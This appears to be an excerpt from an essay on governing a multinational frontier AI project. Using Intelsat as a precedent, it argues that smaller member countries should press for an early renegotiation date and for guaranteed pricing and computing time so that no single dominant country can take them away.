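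The size of the potential gains also makes it riskier to concede control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member. If one country directs the project, smaller members have little protection against that power.

Smaller members also cannot count on American control declining as it did at Intelsat. Renegotiation at Intelsat began five years after the founding, when everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft would postpone a permanent agreement until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner. If AGI is as powerful as he expects, a country that has controlled it for five years will have little reason to bargain. Smaller members should insist on an earlier date, while the project still needs their money and chips.

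Countries could also agree to a treaty that gives the largest payer a majority on budgets and research but guarantees every country a standard price and a fixed amount of computing time that no simple majority could take away. The United States had most of the votes at Intelsat, yet poor countries paid the same price as everyone else.
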